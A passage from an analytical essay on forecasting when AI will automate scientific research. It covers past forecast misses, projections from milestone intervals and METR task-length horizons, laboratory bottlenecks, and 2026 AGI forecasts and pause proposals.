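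The rule fails for older forecasts. Chess games and formal proofs can both be scored exactly, but Simon and Newell's forecasts for both were decades too early. Being able to check answers didn't help while computers were slow and programs hardly ever produced a good one. More recently, scores on SWE-Bench Verified also rose less than forecasters expected in 2025, and fewer of the 2016 survey's milestones arrived by 2022 than the researchers' probabilities implied.

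Other forecasts underestimated how long it takes to put a capability to use. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better than them within five years. Programs have since matched radiologists on some narrow tests of reading scans, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists. IBM's attempt to turn Watson's quiz-show success into cancer treatment is a similar case. There is less evidence for medicines, because few people have published forecasts with dates that anyone could check. In its 2020 announcement, Exscientia claimed only to have shortened the early research. Readers who took this to mean that AI-designed medicines would soon be on sale were wrong.

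Practical results have not always come late. AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly double what even a group expecting fast progress had forecast. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems every week. This comparison doesn't test a forecast, and most of those users aren't scientists, but it shows that people can adopt a product quickly when they need only a web browser to use it.

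AlphaFold is a counterexample from laboratory science. It took two years, half as long as AlQuraishi had suggested in 2018. The measured structures already existed or were on the way, so no one had to wait for new experiments. In biology, the 2025 forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would move from "medium" to "high" in its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did.

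Whether a result came early or late therefore depended less on the field than on the steps that remained after the AI's work was finished. Hospitals, regulators and clinical trials add steps that software can't shorten much, and forecasters who looked mainly at the software left them out.

### Forgotten forecasts

Patterns drawn from well-known forecasts are suspect, because people retell the ones that failed badly. In November 2024, 73 Metaculus users gave a 1% chance to *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* before July 2025, a question by clearthis and Caracoa. They were right, but few people remember it. Another Metaculus question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, stood at 58% in January 2025, which also looks good now.

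Even well-calibrated forecasters would have some large misses. If each of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones had a one-in-ten chance of arriving far ahead of its median date, about three would, and they would get most of the attention. The early arrival of the Atari and poker milestones is about what one would expect from chance alone.

Even a very accurate forecast can be luck. On 20 July 2026, someone posting as Myk wrote that the Riemann Hypothesis would fall on 21 November, the day the independent checkers confirmed the proof. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem, which had long been proved, would fall in February 2027. Matt Schwartz has a better claim to foresight. In December 2024 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200 at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and he won six weeks before the deadline.

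People also misremember what they once believed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that 20 years ago he and his colleagues would have named AI solving a Clay Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. He now says he was wrong about AI and criticises people who respond to each new result by setting a harder test. But he recalls a general attitude, with no date or probability attached, so nobody can score it the way they can score Christiano's 8% forecast.

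## Estimates of the time left until useful automated science

Useful automated science here means AI that regularly produces useful research with people only supervising. Forecasters can estimate when this will happen by extrapolating from the dates of past milestones or from the length of the tasks that AI completes. They can also estimate how much of a research project AI could not speed up, which limits the benefit but doesn't give a date.

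### Projecting from past intervals

If major steps arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ (lambda) a month, the chance that the next one takes longer than t months is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the calculation needs a *prior*, a weight given to each possible rate before anyone looks at the record. The standard prior gives each rate a weight of 1/λ, which makes a rate between one step a decade and one a year as likely as a rate between one and ten a year.

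The record then shifts the weights towards the rates that fit it best. If there are n intervals that add up to S months, averaging over all the rates gives:

P(next interval is longer than t) = (S / (S + t))ⁿ

The three intervals between the Atari paper, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the Riemann proof total 155 months. The chance that the next step, useful automated science, takes longer than 40 months is (155/195)³, or about 50%, so the median date is early 2030. The 80% range is about 5 months to 15 years. The chance of reaching this step by the end of 2027 is 22%.

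That range is wide mostly because we assume that steps arrive at random. Even if we knew that the true rate was three steps per 155 months, the range would still run from 5 months to 10 years.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption, since AI companies have far more money, chips and researchers than in 2013. The formula uses only the total, so it gives the same answer whether the intervals are getting longer or shorter. If progress is speeding up, 40 months is too long.

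The number of milestones matters even more. One milestone between Atari and Riemann gives two intervals, with a median of 64 months. Five milestones (adding AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and Co-Scientist) give six intervals, with a median of 19 months. Starting from TD-Gammon in 1992 and counting four intervals gives more than six years.

Automated science also may not be the next step. If it is the step after next, the same assumptions give a median of about eight years. The method is mainly useful as a check on overconfidence, since these dates alone don't justify being nearly certain about 2027 or nearly certain that automated science is decades away.

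### Projecting from task length

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, it first times people with suitable expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their success rates. The *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In simplified form, the curve is:

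P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, H was at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its horizon for 80% success as about 4 hours. If H was exactly 16 hours, b would be 1, and the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks. It would reach 99% success on tasks about ten minutes long.

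METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. If a set contains only five such tasks, one lucky success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. Adding long tasks is expensive because timing ten experts on a month-long task would use ten months of skilled labour.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer, although the times people would need for them are METR's estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

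A working month is about 167 hours, and 1,000 hours is about half a working year. The number of doublings needed to get from 16 hours to 1,000 is:

log₂(1,000 / 16) ≈ 6

A 167-hour task is 3.4 doublings away. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but more recent estimates are around four months. The first two rows below start from METR's figure for March 2026, and the last two start from OpenAI's records of its own research, where agents succeeded on roughly half of three-hour tasks in October.

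| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 167 hours | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 1,000 hours | March 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3 hours, October 2026 | 167 hours | September 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3 hours, October 2026 | 1,000 hours | July 2029 | September 2031 |

So far the faster rate fits better. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 45 hours, close to a working week, by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

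### Why real research lags behind the time horizon

The most obvious objection is that METR's tasks are mostly software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often cite the results as a sign that AI will soon replace many kinds of knowledge worker. However, an agent that can do programming that would take a person a month may still be unable to do biology research of the same length.

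METR times good general programmers who are new to the task. Naam notes that someone who knows the project well might work up to ten times faster. A task that METR rates at 16 hours could therefore take the person who would normally do it less than two hours.

This may explain much of the gap between METR's figures and OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's November update on its own research, agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than their March rate on tasks half as long. At that level of success, the horizon more than doubled in seven months, so OpenAI's agents are behind METR's figures but do not seem to be improving much more slowly.

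Naam reaches a more sceptical conclusion by looking at the length of tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He estimates this at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. Both trends can be real, since agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing some short ones because of missing information or faulty tools.

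The relevant success rate depends on whether anyone can check the result. If a proof checker can reject bad attempts, an agent with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. But if a project has ten steps in a row and nobody can tell which have failed, an agent that gets each step right half the time will complete about one project in a thousand correctly. At 80% per step, it would complete about one in nine correctly.

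The kind of task can matter as much as how long it takes. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved code that runs finished models.

The hardest problem for a projection is that research often has no clear goal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who had given an agent two unpublished research questions, was not surprised by the results. A 1,000-hour horizon on METR's checkable tasks would not show that AI could choose a worthwhile project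 of that length.

### Time that AI cannot shorten

Time horizons count hours of human work, so they leave out the weeks spent waiting for cells to grow. Suppose a biology project takes 100 weeks, and 70 of those are laboratory time that AI cannot shorten. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 70 weeks:

overall speed-up = 100 / 70 ≈ 1.4

If AI did the thinking only ten times faster, the project would take 73 weeks, which is nearly as good. Beyond that point, a smarter model would hardly shorten the project unless it also changed the laboratory work.

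*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based science better than people, and asks what would then hold science back. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, accepts the objection that such an AI would also be better at choosing experiments and judging evidence, but replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made. Time on telescopes and particle accelerators is limited, and a sample may need weeks of preparation or a safety review.

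But the 70 weeks may not be fixed. Suppose they consist of 14 experiments, each lasting five weeks, which the researchers run one after another. AI could reduce the total in several ways:

| Change, added to those above it | Laboratory time | Speed-up with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 weeks | 1.4 |
| Better choices halve the number of experiments | 35 weeks | 2.9 |
| Robots run four of the remaining seven at the same time | 20 weeks | 5 |
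| A simulation replaces one of the other three | 15 weeks | 6.7 |

The numbers are invented, but each change has some basis. For example, Ross King's robots chose their experiments so that they would need fewer. Parallel robots help only if the experiments don't depend on one another's results, and DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories work best where samples and procedures are standard. Researchers need real measurements to know where they can trust simulations. If one of the experiments is a year-long trial, the project cannot take less than 52 weeks, and the speed-up is at most a factor of 1.9.

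Mathematics has no such minimum. DeBardeleben cites a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. Contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the table's 126 entries in roughly the first nine months of 2026. He doesn't claim that AI caused all of these changes, and the earlier records are incomplete.

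Even in mathematics, AI may produce results faster than people can read them. OpenAI says the average result in its October release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time. A specialist could easily spend longer than that reading one manuscript. Faster mathematics will not by itself do much for biology, where, as Neuroskeptic points out, progress almost never stalls for lack of a proof.

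The computing needed to train and test models is AI research's equivalent of laboratory time. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's recent doubling in pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing would prevent any large speed-up. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later.

Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on what caused the doubling. METR's researchers estimate that AI could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If AI was the main cause, better models could speed up research further, but if spending was, the acceleration will last only as long as companies can keep increasing their budgets so quickly.

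### What current forecasts define

The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher together with the research-intern target. The 2028 date applies only to AI research, and it is a goal as well as a forecast. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI could do the mental tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI could also match exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

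Legg has given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 since a 2011 blog post, according to ITHome's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure for minimal AGI, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia then reported that he had raised it to 65% after November's scientific results. Its article does not quote him or specify which level of AGI he meant, so the new figure is less certain than the old one. If it is right, the increase is fairly modest given that it followed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

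Neither of Legg's levels matches automated science. An AI system could run useful research projects in mathematics while still failing at everyday tasks, so automated science could come before minimal AGI. It could also come later in fields that depend on slow experiments.

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April 2026 he had listed continuous learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning among the problems still to solve.

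The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now has one of the earliest forecasts. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the group's estimate. If no one tries to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028.

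According to Exame, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers wrote in September that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This estimate is close to the table's date for 1,000-hour tasks at the faster rate and has the same weaknesses. Earlier in the year, the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues described a range of outcomes as plausible rather than giving a single date. Progress up to 2030, it said, could slow or stop, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically.

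The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, but under a very demanding definition that requires AI to do better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results. According to Understanding AI, the institute's superforecasters had also given only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

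The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, partly because companies have made recent gains by increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning from a very low level. If reinforcement learning's share of a company's training computing rises from 1% to 50%, the amount grows fiftyfold even if the total stays the same. After that, the share can only double once more, and any further growth must come from a larger total.

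Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports the exchange. LeCun's objection is much stronger for laboratory work that needs skilful robots than for mathematics.

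| Forecaster | What would exist | Forecast | Made or last repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that fully automates AI research | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 | September 2026 |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI that can do research projects lasting months | Possibly mid-2028 | September 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028; reportedly now 65% | September 2026; November 2026 |
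| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than most professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Only the AI Futures Project's forecast and Legg's reported 65% take November's results into account. None of the definitions requires AI to make discoveries regularly in biology or chemistry, although the broader ones would probably include much of the thinking those discoveries require. The early dates mostly come from people who build AI or study its dangers. They know the systems well, but Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to get governments and the public to take AI seriously.

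### Pauses and regulation

Most of these dates assume that companies keep developing AI at close to full speed. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its newest models in the summer of 2026 made little difference on this scale. A lasting limit would matter much more. Going from the 40-hour horizon of September 2026 to 1,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings, so a limit that lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight would move the date from April 2028 to October 2029.

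Pachocki called for an industry-wide cap on AI development in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, wants a pause until safety and security are much better. Speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that could kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones calls fear of such a disaster in the next few months an outlier view, even among people who worry about AI taking over.

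Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. Until they are in place, companies decide how much outside evaluators can see. Audits would not necessarily slow AI development, but they could give governments a reason to slow it.

Rapid progress makes regulation more likely, especially if it leads to a serious accident. A pause is therefore most likely to upset the forecasts with the earliest dates. A limit on training new models would have less effect on science that can use existing ones. Mathematicians could keep using GPT-6 Astra and Claude, and biologists would still have a backlog of AI-generated hypotheses to test.
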